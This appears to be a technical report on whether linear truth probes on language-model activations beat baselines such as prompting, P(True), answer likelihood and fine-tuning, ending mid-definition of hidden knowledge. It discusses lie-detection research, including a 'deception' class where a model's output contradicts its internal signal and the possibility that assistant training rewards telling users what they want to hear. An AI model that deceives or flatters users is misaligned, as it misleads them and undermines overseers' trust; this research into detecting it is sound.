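# Baselines for truth probes: do linear probes beat asking the model?

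## What a truth probe is compared with

A truth probe is a linear classifier that labels statements true or false from a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer and token position as it processes text. Researchers fit the classifier on statements whose truth they know and then apply it to new ones. These probes interest researchers in large part because language models produce falsehoods for more than one reason. Sometimes a model lacks the relevant fact, but *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points to cases in which a model apparently has the fact and generates the falsehood anyway. Because a probe reads activations, it might distinguish the two cases.

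A truth probe's score is informative only if it beats the scores of simpler methods, called baselines, on the same items. The simplest baseline is to ask the model whether each item is true. The margin is the probe's score minus the best baseline's score, so it depends as much on which baselines the researchers ran, and how well they ran them, as on the probe.

### From a statement to a probability

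Take the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which Marks and Tegmark use in one of their experiments. A language model first splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the vector at every position. The attention block adds information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block adds the result of processing that position on its own:

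new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total is called the residual stream, and most truth probes read from it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

The model's output probabilities are only for the next token. After "The city of Chicago is in", they show how likely "Canada" is to come next. After the full stop, they show how the text might continue, which usually has little to do with whether the sentence was true. To judge truth from the output, one has to add a question or otherwise make the next token depend on whether the sentence is true. A probe doesn't require this, because it uses the model's internal vector at the full stop.

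The probes read the vector at the full stop because it can draw on the whole sentence. Attention only runs backwards, so the vector over "Chicago" contains nothing about "Canada". Marks and Tegmark also tested this choice directly. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked for TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one location at a time. The copy shifted the output towards TRUE at some locations, including a group over the statement's last word and its full stop. They therefore read their probes' input from the full stop at layer 15.

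### Fitting the probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical recipe. Their city dataset holds 1,594 statements of the Chicago type, half of them true, of which they use 1,116 for fitting and keep 478 for the test. They run each statement through the model and record the activation *h* at the final token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their main model, *h* has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. They subtract the average training activation *μ* and fit a vector of weights *w*, so that

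p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds up the products, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression picks *w* by searching for the weights that make the known labels of the training statements as probable as possible.

Suppose the centred activation for the Chicago statement is (0.8, −1.5, 0.2) and the weights are (0.5, 1.2, −1.0). These numbers are invented, and the real vector has thousands of dimensions rather than three. The weighted sum is 0.4 − 1.8 − 0.2 = −1.6, and σ(−1.6) is about 0.17, so the probe labels the statement false.

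This probe has 4,096 weights but only 1,116 training statements, so it can fit almost any labelling of them, even a random one. Only a test on held-out statements can show whether it has found anything general. Marks and Tegmark split their data 80/20 and try both logistic regression and a "mass-mean" probe, whose direction is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. The choice of layer also affects the result. Poulis and colleagues found that probes on city statements were nearly perfect from layer 4, while probes on arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate only much deeper in the network. Trying every layer and reporting the best gives the probe a small advantage that a single prompt does not have.

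### Accuracy, AUROC and the 50% bar

Accuracy is the share of statements that a method labels correctly, and it depends on a threshold, the score above which the method calls a statement true. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, and it needs no threshold. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.8, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.17 (again invented). With a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy is 75%, because the method labels the false statement at 0.7 as true. The AUROC is 1.0, because both true statements score above both false ones. A method can therefore rank statements perfectly and still have mediocre accuracy if its threshold is badly placed, which matters for baselines that read the model's output probabilities.

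On balanced data, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. A probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 still distinguishes true statements from false ones, but it tends to score the false ones higher. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on plain city statements and applied them to the same kind of statement with "not" in it. For probes from layers 4 to 10, the AUROC fell to about 0, which means the separation was almost complete but reversed.

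Guessing is a poor baseline for a truth probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the wider method, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and points out that this score can't be called high or low without a comparison. If most of the items belong to one class, always naming that class beats 50%. Part of the score may also come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear probe to label words with their parts of speech, and it reached an accuracy of 97.2. When they gave each word an arbitrary label instead, which a probe can reproduce only by memorising words, the same kind of probe still reached 71.2. This control works because the same words recur in the training and test data. Truth is a property of whole sentences, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend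 the control to such properties.

A classifier can also sometimes predict the labels from the wording of the statements alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the sequences of letters and words in Marks and Tegmark's statements. They reached accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97 on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but only 0.46 on the city statements. The city accuracy is low because Marks and Tegmark drew the false country for each city in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a sentence that ends in "Canada" is no more likely to be false than one that ends in "China". A probe accuracy of 0.97 would therefore be impressive on the city statements but would show almost nothing on the number comparisons, where the wording alone is enough to reach it.

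Garg suggests expressing every score as a fraction of the range between a floor and a ceiling, (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor), where the floor is the score achievable from simple inputs and the ceiling is the score achievable from the full input. The margin in this report is the probe's score minus the score of the strongest baseline of any kind, including baselines that use the model's output.

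### The Chicago statement under each method

All scores in this subsection are invented for illustration. The probe gives the Chicago statement 0.17, as before.

Zero-shot prompting means asking the model whether a statement is true without giving it solved examples. For example, the prompt might be "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?", followed by the statement and "Answer:". Suppose the statement is false, but the model gives the token "TRUE" a probability of 0.30 and "FALSE" a probability of 0.20. The model's answer is TRUE, which is wrong. P(True) turns the same probabilities into a graded score, usually by rescaling them so that the two options sum to 1. Here the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60.

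Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. Marks and Tegmark's prompt for the Chicago statement begins with a sentence placing Tokyo in Japan, labelled TRUE, and one placing Hanoi in Poland, labelled FALSE. Suppose the model now gives TRUE a probability of 0.45 and FALSE 0.40, so TRUE is still ahead by 0.05. If the typical gap across all the test statements is 0.25, the Chicago statement is well towards the false end. Threshold setting uses this comparison to move the cut-off between true and false. For their few-shot baseline, Marks and Tegmark chose the cut-off that classified half of the statements as true, which improved the result by a few percentage points. With that cut-off, the Chicago statement counts as false, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

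Answer likelihood measures the probability a model gives to an answer, without asking the model whether a statement is true. To test the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", a researcher can ask "In which country is the city of Chicago?" The model might give "Canada" a probability of 0.03 and "the United States" 0.70, which is a clear and correct rejection of the statement.

Fine-tuning uses the labelled statements to adjust the model's own weights, and the researcher then asks the model again. The fine-tuned model might give TRUE a rescaled probability of 0.05. Two other baselines exclude what the model has learned. The first fits a probe in the same way on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights, and might give 0.49. The second is a text-only classifier, which uses the words but no activations, and would stay near 0.50 on the city data.

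A probe's margin is calculated over a whole test set, not from a single statement. Suppose that on the test set the probe has an AUROC of 0.97, P(True) has 0.90 and answer likelihood has 0.95. The probe beats guessing, which scores 0.50, by 0.47 and P(True) by 0.07, but its margin over this set of baselines is 0.02 because the margin is measured against the strongest one, answer likelihood. If fine-tuning is added as a baseline and reaches 0.98, the margin becomes −0.01.

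### What each method is allowed

| Method | Labelled data | Access to the model | Explicit question "is this true?" | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | Hundreds or thousands of statements | Activations | Usually no | Fitting a small classifier, often at every layer |
| Zero-shot prompting | None | Text output | Yes | None beyond one run per statement |
| Few-shot prompting | A few examples, more if labels guide the choice of prompt | Text output or token probabilities | Yes | A longer prompt for every statement |
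| P(True) | None, or a few examples | Token probabilities | Yes | As for prompting |
| Answer likelihood | None | Token probabilities | No | One score per candidate answer |
| Fine-tuning | As much as the probe | Weights, with permission to change them | Usually yes | Training the model |
| Probe on an untrained network | As much as the probe | Activations of a random network | No | As for the probe |
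| Text-only classifier | As much as the probe | None | No | Fitting a small classifier |

Threshold setting adds a requirement of its own, since it presupposes a batch of statements and a known proportion of true ones.

In most published comparisons, the probe and the prompting method differ in several ways at once. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a linear probe and P(True) on the same simple statements, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The probe had a labelled training set, the activations and a choice of layers, but no question in its input. P(True) had six solved examples, the output probabilities and an explicit question. If one method had scored higher, the result would not have shown which of these differences was responsible. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the same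 imbalance in their own experiments. Their probes learned from many labelled examples while the model answered zero-shot, so they say the probes' greater accuracy might not seem surprising.

Some studies change only the context in which a probe reads a statement. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on the same statements with and without the line "Is the following correct?" in front. For the city statements, the two probe directions were almost at right angles, so the question changes what a probe learns. A question also helped some probes transfer. At layer 25, a probe fitted on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to factual statements without a question, but reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 with one. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) placed a few solved examples before the items their probes judged, and accuracy generally rose. A prompted model and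 a probe on bare statements therefore differ in context as well as in access to the model's activations. Researchers can remove the difference in context by giving the probe the same prompt.

### Two questions to keep apart

For someone who just wants the best classifier and has a thousand labelled statements and access to the model's weights, the methods that can fairly be compared with a probe include fine-tuning. This user doesn't care whether the information came from the model or from the labels, as long as the classifier works on the statements they need to classify.

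A model knows more than it says, in the sense used here, if its activations carry information about truth that its output does not reveal under any reasonable way of asking. In the invented example, the zero-shot reply accepts the Chicago statement, but the probe and the answer likelihoods both reject it. The disagreement between probe and reply is therefore not evidence that the model knows more than it says, because its output did contain the information and the zero-shot question did not elicit it. Such failures are easy to produce. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tried several phrasings on 16 models and found that minimal changes to the instructions could skew zero-shot results.

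A probe can be more accurate than the model's own answers without showing that the model knows which statements are true. The probe may have learned from its labels a pattern that happens to correlate with truth in one dataset. Even if the activations do contain a truth signal, the model may not use it, as Belinkov stresses. A probe's failure is also inconclusive. If the probe on the Chicago statement had failed, that would show only that a linear classifier could not recover the answer from the activations at the full stop in that layer.

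## Where probe and output disagree, and what fine-tuning changes

A probe can be more accurate than the model's own answers only if the two disagree on some statements. *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu and colleagues' comparison of probes with zero-shot answers, examines those statements. It uses two models that are small and old by current standards, GPT2-XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters).

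The researchers used three datasets. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about short passages, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains claims about named people, places and things that a reader can check with common sense. The study calls the zero-shot question a "query". GPT-J had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Query | Probe | Probe minus query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 0.7 |
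| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 4.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 20.6 |

The probe's largest lead, 20.6 points on CREAK, is the hardest to interpret. The query was close to guessing there, and Liu and colleagues expect that better prompts exist, so some of the lead probably reflects a poor prompt. On BoolQ the two methods barely differ, and always answering "yes" would do roughly as well as either unless the classes are rebalanced, because about 62% of the answers in the original dataset are "yes". SciQ is the most useful of the three because the query works well there and the probe still leads.

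### Three kinds of disagreement

The probe's 4.5-point advantage on SciQ is a net figure, so it doesn't measure how often the model has the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. For example, the probe might be right and the query wrong on 10% of the items, with the reverse on 5.5%. Liu and colleagues therefore plotted each item by the probabilities that the query and the probe gave to the right answer. They sorted the disagreements into three classes. The examples below illustrate each class with the Chicago statement, for which the right answer is "false", and invented probabilities.

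Liu and colleagues use "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the query is confidently wrong. For a false statement, the probe might give "false" a probability of 0.95 while the query gives it 0.04. Stephen Casper, who presented the work for the group in December 2023, put the word in quotation marks himself, since the two probabilities don't show whether the model intends to deceive.

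In confabulation, either the probe or the query is uncertain. For example, the probe might give "false" a probability of 0.90 while the query gives it 0.48. The model then answers "true", but only by 0.52 to 0.48. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the word differently, defining confabulation as a reconstruction from patterns that the model does not recognise as wrong, which would include confident errors.

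Heterogeneity means that the probe does better on some inputs and the query on others. For example, the probe might assign the right answer a probability of 0.85 on the Chicago statement, where the query assigns it 0.40, and the numbers might be reversed on a statement about chemistry. This class describes a dataset more than a single item.

If the probe were more accurate than the model's output because the model conceals knowledge, the plots should show a cluster of items in the "deception" corner and few in the opposite one. Casper reports that Liu and colleagues found no such cluster. The points spread fairly evenly on both sides of the diagonal, and confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for much more of the disagreement than "deception" did. This is good evidence against the concealment explanation for these two models on these datasets. It is weaker evidence about current models,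 because GPT2-XL and GPT-J were trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants, and assistant training might reward models for telling users what they want to hear.

Newer models show confident disagreement on some datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared P(True) on Qwen2-7B with a score based on how close an activation lies to the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. On SciQ and two other standard datasets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 and the internal score 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the internal score stayed at 0.93. The paper attributes this gap to the model confidently asserting the misconception, so that its output reflects what it believes and not what is correct. If that is right, the internal score cannot be measuring what the model believes. It may respond to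 something that misconceptions in this dataset have in common.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested directly which of the two a probe follows. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. Lu took one correct and one incorrect answer per question, asked the same model whether each was correct, and kept the pairs in which both verdicts were confident (a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3). This gives four groups:

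- A: correct answers that the model endorses
- B: correct answers that the model rejects
- C: wrong answers that the model endorses
- D: wrong answers that the model rejects

A probe should score B above C if it tracks truth, and the reverse if it tracks the model's own verdict. Lu fitted a mass-mean probe using only correctness labels from one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rank C above B (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874 for that ordering).

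Lu then separated the two signals. With μ for the average activation of a group,

verdict direction = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness direction = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The verdict direction compares endorsed with rejected answers while correctness stays fixed, and the correctness direction compares correct with wrong answers while the verdict stays fixed. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the direction one gets from examples in which truth and verdict always match. On the other subject's conflict groups, the verdict direction predicted the verdict with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928, but the correctness direction predicted correctness worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441. Even within one subject, the correctness direction's AUROC was above 0.5 in only one of eight cases, Llama-3.1-8B on maths.

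Lu selected these conflicts, so they don't show how often truth and the model's verdict differ in ordinary use. The directions are also simple differences of averages, so a classifier fitted to the target subject might do better. But because truth and verdict usually agree, a probe could reach high overall accuracy by following the verdict. In that case, asking the model should work about as well as the probe, which is consistent with the small differences on Qwen2-7B's standard datasets.

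### Calibration and combining the two

Liu and colleagues traced much of the probe's lead to calibration. When their probe gave a probability of 0.7, it was right about 70% of the time, whereas the query's probabilities did not match its accuracy. The probe did better on uncertain answers but did not have a larger share of confident, correct ones.

It may seem odd that better calibration can raise accuracy. Suppose the query gives "true" a probability of 0.55 on 100 statements, of which only 40 are true. With a cut-off of 0.5 it calls them all true and gets 40 right. A calibrated method gives all of them 0.40, calls them all false and gets 60 right. Accuracy on this group rises by 20 points, although the calibrated method can't tell the true statements from the false ones any better than the query can. The AUROC within the group is 0.5 for both. (These numbers are invented.)

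The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts items into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_j / N) × |confidence_j − accuracy_j|

Here n_j is the number of items in bin j, N is the total number of items, and the other two terms are the average confidence and accuracy within the bin. A perfectly calibrated method has an ECE of 0.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe on EF-8B, a forecasting model, with the probability that the model writes at the end of its answer. The two were about equally good at telling good forecasts from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the written probability, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. On questions from a news source outside the training data, the probe's ECE rose to 0.140, still below the written probability's 0.178. *Reasoning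 Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that probes on models that reason at length before answering also tend to be well calibrated on the kind of data the probes were trained on, with ECEs below 0.1 and AUROCs above 0.7.

A poor method can also have a low ECE. If 70% of a model's answers are correct and it always states a confidence of 0.7, its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder form of this in five Qwen2.5 models. The models' stated confidence clustered near their average accuracy, so it looked well calibrated but discriminated poorly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a probe could detect when a chain of reasoning was working from corrupted input, while stated confidence mostly reflected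 whether the final output looked plausible. A comparison therefore needs both AUROC and ECE, and a probe that beats stated confidence may still do worse than P(True).

Because the probe and the query often err on different items, Liu and colleagues also combined them in a weighted average:

p = λ × p_probe + (1 − λ) × p_query

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two statements are true, the probe gives them 0.9 and 0.4, and the query gives them 0.3 and 0.8. Each method gets one right. With λ = 0.5, both averages are 0.6, so both statements are classified as true. In some cases the actual ensemble was more accurate than either method alone, which could happen only because the query was right on some items that the probe missed. Casper recommends such ensembles to anyone who wants the best lie detector. Choosing λ well takes labelled examples, so an ensemble doesn't make the comparison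 between probe and query fairer.

### Giving the query the same labels

To offset the probe's advantage of having labels, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on examples from a dataset and then queried it. The fine-tuned query beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Casper also described an unpublished check that trained on consistency between contrasting versions of a statement instead of truth labels. The fine-tuned model again did better.

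This control covers one small model. It also makes the comparison unequal in a different way, because the probe on GPT2-XL has 1,600 weights, while fine-tuning can adjust up to 1.5 billion. Fine-tuning can change what the model computes, so the result doesn't directly show what the original model's activations contain.

A larger test came from Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. The task was to predict whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. They used LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat versions of all three, and trained on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets. They tried three ways of using these labels:

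- a small neural network on the last-layer activations of the unchanged model
- the same network, with changes to the model's weights as well
- changes to the weights, with the question of correctness put to the model in words

To change the weights they used LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Kapoor and colleagues set r to 8. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B and A together contain 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million numbers in W. They also penalised differences between the tuned model's predictions and the original model's. Without the penalty, the average ECE was 29.9% instead of 10.8%, while AUROC changed little (70.2% and 71.6%).

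The tests used MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 subjects. On multiple-choice questions, the network trained on the unmodified model's activations beat prompting. When the model had to write its own answer, good results required fine-tuning the model's weights, and also asking it in words improved them further. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Fine-tuning also carried over better to a new format. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions judged written answers better than the network on unmodified activations did, even when that network was trained on written answers.

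These results count against probes, though not decisively. The network was more flexible than a linear probe, but it read only the last layer, and truth probes often do best at earlier layers. A linear probe on whichever layer worked best might have come closer.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested their tuned models on programming, which was absent from the training data. On 62 easy coding problems, AUROC rose from 66.2% with a zero-shot question to 85.1% after fine-tuning for Mistral 7B, and from 47.1% to 70.2% for its instruction-tuned version. LLaMA-2 7B rose from 56.9% to 80.0%, but it solved only two of the problems (3.2%), so its figures mean little. Calibration improved greatly for Mistral 7B and worsened slightly for the other two models.

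For newer models, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, give a stronger baseline. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, so that it estimates whether a named model's answer is correct. It never sees the other model's activations. On MMLU it compares as follows with the target model's own P(True):

| Model that answered | Own P(True), AUROC | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, AUROC | Own P(True), ECE | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, ECE |
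|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B were not among the eight models in the training data. Llama3-70B's P(True), at 0.584, is a very weak baseline for a probe to beat. The same probe would need about 0.85 to match a smaller model given only the text of the answer. Qwen3-32B's own P(True), by contrast, already ranks answers almost as well as the fine-tuned model does, and fine-tuning mostly improves calibration.

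Calibration can also be improved with little data. When Xiao and colleagues moved their model from MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its AUROC held up but its ECE rose to 0.105. They then used 5% of the TriviaQA data to learn a correction from stated to actual probabilities, which cut the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC at 0.896. If a probe beats the model's output only on calibration, the obvious baseline to try is that output with a similar correction.

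### Does fine-tuning draw out knowledge or add it?

Querying a fine-tuned model is a fair test of what the original model knew if fine-tuning only taught it to report what it already represented, but a weaker test if fine-tuning added knowledge. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives formal definitions that distinguish these two cases, but most of the evidence so far is less direct.

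One argument that fine-tuning draws out knowledge the model already has is based on the size of the training data. A thousand yes/no labels carry at most a thousand bits of information, and the labeled statements can teach facts only about the things they mention. If the test statements are about other things, the relevant facts must come from the model's original training. This argument fails where training and test items overlap in content, and it doesn't rule out shortcuts, such as relying on a style of wording that is more common in wrong answers.

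Fine-tuning can add facts when the training data supplies them. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model was fine-tuned on the identifier codes of medical terms. It learned all of the codes for terms where it had shown some latent knowledge beforehand, and 60% of the codes it apparently didn't know. Prior knowledge also made learning faster.

Kapoor and colleagues tested for a shortcut in which a model learns that answers on a topic such as organic chemistry are often wrong, and lowers its confidence for the whole topic whether or not it knows the answer. They kept the questions and correctness labels in the training data but replaced the model's answers with incorrect options, so the model could learn only the link between question and label. The resulting model did much worse than one trained on the real answers, which shows that the full method does more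 than recognise hard topics. But the model trained on replaced answers did about as well as the network on unchanged activations. Classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings (vectors from separate text-processing models) also matched that network, so in this experiment the activations added little to the information in the text.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes on activations taken after a model has read a question but before it starts to answer. On models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, generalized to other factual datasets, and beat both the models' stated confidence and baselines that use no activations. Because the probes generalized, they are unlikely to have learned only which topics are hard in one dataset. The choice of layer may partly explain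 why these results conflict with those of Kapoor and colleagues, who used only the last layer.

Another way to test for private knowledge is to have a different model judge the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, after fine-tuning, judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Xiao and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and attribute it to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. When they hid the answers to make this knowledge less useful, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B reached 78.2% on the same task. This near tie is weak evidence, because Llama3-70B gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would score about the same. The comparisons with visible answers are more informative, and suggest that a fine-tuned judge relies mainly on knowing the subject, which gives a model no special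 advantage in judging its own answers.

Fine-tuning complicates tests in which the model judges its own answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour far better than the original models did, but that the tuning also changed the behaviour. Scoring the tuned model's predictions against the old behaviour therefore overstates its self-knowledge, and researchers need to collect its behaviour again. This problem affects studies of self-evaluation more than tests on fixed statements, because the truth of the Chicago statement, for example, doesn't depend on the model.

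*HARISSA* (2026), a system for running language models on local devices, combines the two methods. It first fine-tunes a model on graded answers with LoRA, then fits logistic-regression probes to the tuned model's activations, using that model's own answers. Fine-tuning on the graded answers has already changed the activations the probe reads, so a high probe score would not show that the original model represented correctness in the same way.

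## Answer likelihood and self-checking in question answering

A language model gives every text a probability, so one cheap way to judge a statement is to look at how probable it is. This takes no labels and no question about truth. Each token has a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score for the whole statement:

log P(statement) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

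### Probable statements and true statements

Marks and Tegmark measured how closely this score, computed with LLaMA-2-70B, follows the truth on two of their datasets and on the same statements with "not" added:

| Statements | Correlation between log probability and truth |
|---|---|
| "The city of [city] is in [country]" | 0.85 |
| "The city of [city] is not in [country]" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" | 0.95 |
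| "The Spanish word '[word]' does not mean '[English word]'" | −0.89 |

Negation reverses the correlation because "not" barely weakens the association between a city and its country. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is still France, which makes the statement false.

The table also gives a reason for caution about probes, because a probe that had learned only to recognise probable text would do well on both affirmative datasets. To test such a probe on other datasets, Marks and Tegmark built "likely", a dataset of 10,000 texts without factual claims to judge. They let LLaMA-13B write freely for up to 100 tokens and ended each text with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one. A probe trained to tell these endings apart was accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than guessing on some other datasets, especially those where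 probable statements tend to be false.

Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility. The experiment shows that a detector of probable text is not a general truth detector, but it doesn't show that every truth probe is independent of probability. Training a probe only on affirmative city statements doesn't teach it to separate truth from probability. Adding the negated statements to the training data helps, because they make up half of the examples and the more probable ones tend to be false.

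A direction that tracks probability can also look like a truth direction in causal tests. When Marks and Tegmark added the mass-mean direction from the "likely" dataset to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false translation statements, the output moved 70% of the way to what the model gives for true ones. The direction from the city statements moved it 77% of the way. They suggest that the "likely" direction may work because probability and truth have a 0.95 correlation on the translations.

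The probability a model assigns to a whole statement also reflects things other than its truth. A sentence about an obscure town is less probable than one about Paris whether or not it is true, and longer sentences usually have lower probabilities. Comparing several answers to the same question removes much of this variation.

### Scoring the answers to one question

For a question q and an answer a made up of n tokens, the answer likelihood is

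P(a|q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

This is the probability that the model writes exactly this answer when it samples from its unmodified output distribution. Every additional token lowers the product, so researchers often take the n-th root as well:

P_norm(a|q) = P(a|q)^(1/n)

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.20 and each token of a three-token answer has a probability of 0.50. The short answer has the higher likelihood, 0.20 compared with 0.125, but after length normalisation the long answer scores higher, 0.50 compared with 0.20.

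P(True) instead rescales the probabilities of the model's two possible verdicts on a proposed answer:

P(True) = P("correct" | q, a) / (P("correct" | q, a) + P("incorrect" | q, a))

A model may be unlikely to write an answer and still judge it correct when asked, so likelihood and P(True) can rank the same answers very differently.

### Probes on answers that the model wrote

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared linear probes with both types of score on ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models wrote free-form answers, and the task was to predict which were correct. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", a probe can use the last token of the reply or the last token of the answer itself, "Hartford". The table gives the AUROCs for three of the datasets. WinoBias questions are about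 who a pronoun refers to. The output score is the best of six, which include P(True) and the average or minimum raw score of the answer's tokens.

| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe at last token | Probe at answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
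| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maths | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

At the answer token, the probe leads in every comparison, by 0.04 to 0.33. At the last token, it loses two of the six. The largest leads are on WinoBias, where the output scores are close to guessing. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to another, it rarely beat the best result from the raw token scores.

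They then used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some types of error, such as questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer but occasionally gives the right one. They take this as a sign that the model encodes the right answer and still writes a wrong one.

However, the baselines in that experiment were weak: the model's greedy answer (taking the most probable token at every step), a random choice and a majority vote. A majority vote always fails on questions where at least half of the samples are the same wrong answer. Choosing the answer with the highest P(True) would have been a more informative comparison.

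A probe may also choose correct answers by avoiding unreadable ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to choose among four sampled answers to logic questions. On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect samples, the probe chose a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. But 34 of the 39 questions had at least one unreadable answer, and in 26 of those every readable answer was correct. In a second test with only readable answers, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and a selector that used only surface features was right on 24, a difference too small to be reliable at that sample size.

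### A definition of hidden knowledge

A probe can also reach a high AUROC over many questions by detecting which questions the model usually gets right, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) excludes this possibility by comparing only answers to the same question.

Their definition starts from a fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris. It takes all plausible answers to the question, which here means the names of cities in all their wordings, and pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. For a scoring method S,

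K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages K over every way of phrasing the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 when K is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it counts only perfect rankings. K is close to an AUROC within one question, except that a tie counts as zero.

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score,

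average K(internal score) > max over all external scores of average K(external score) + Δ

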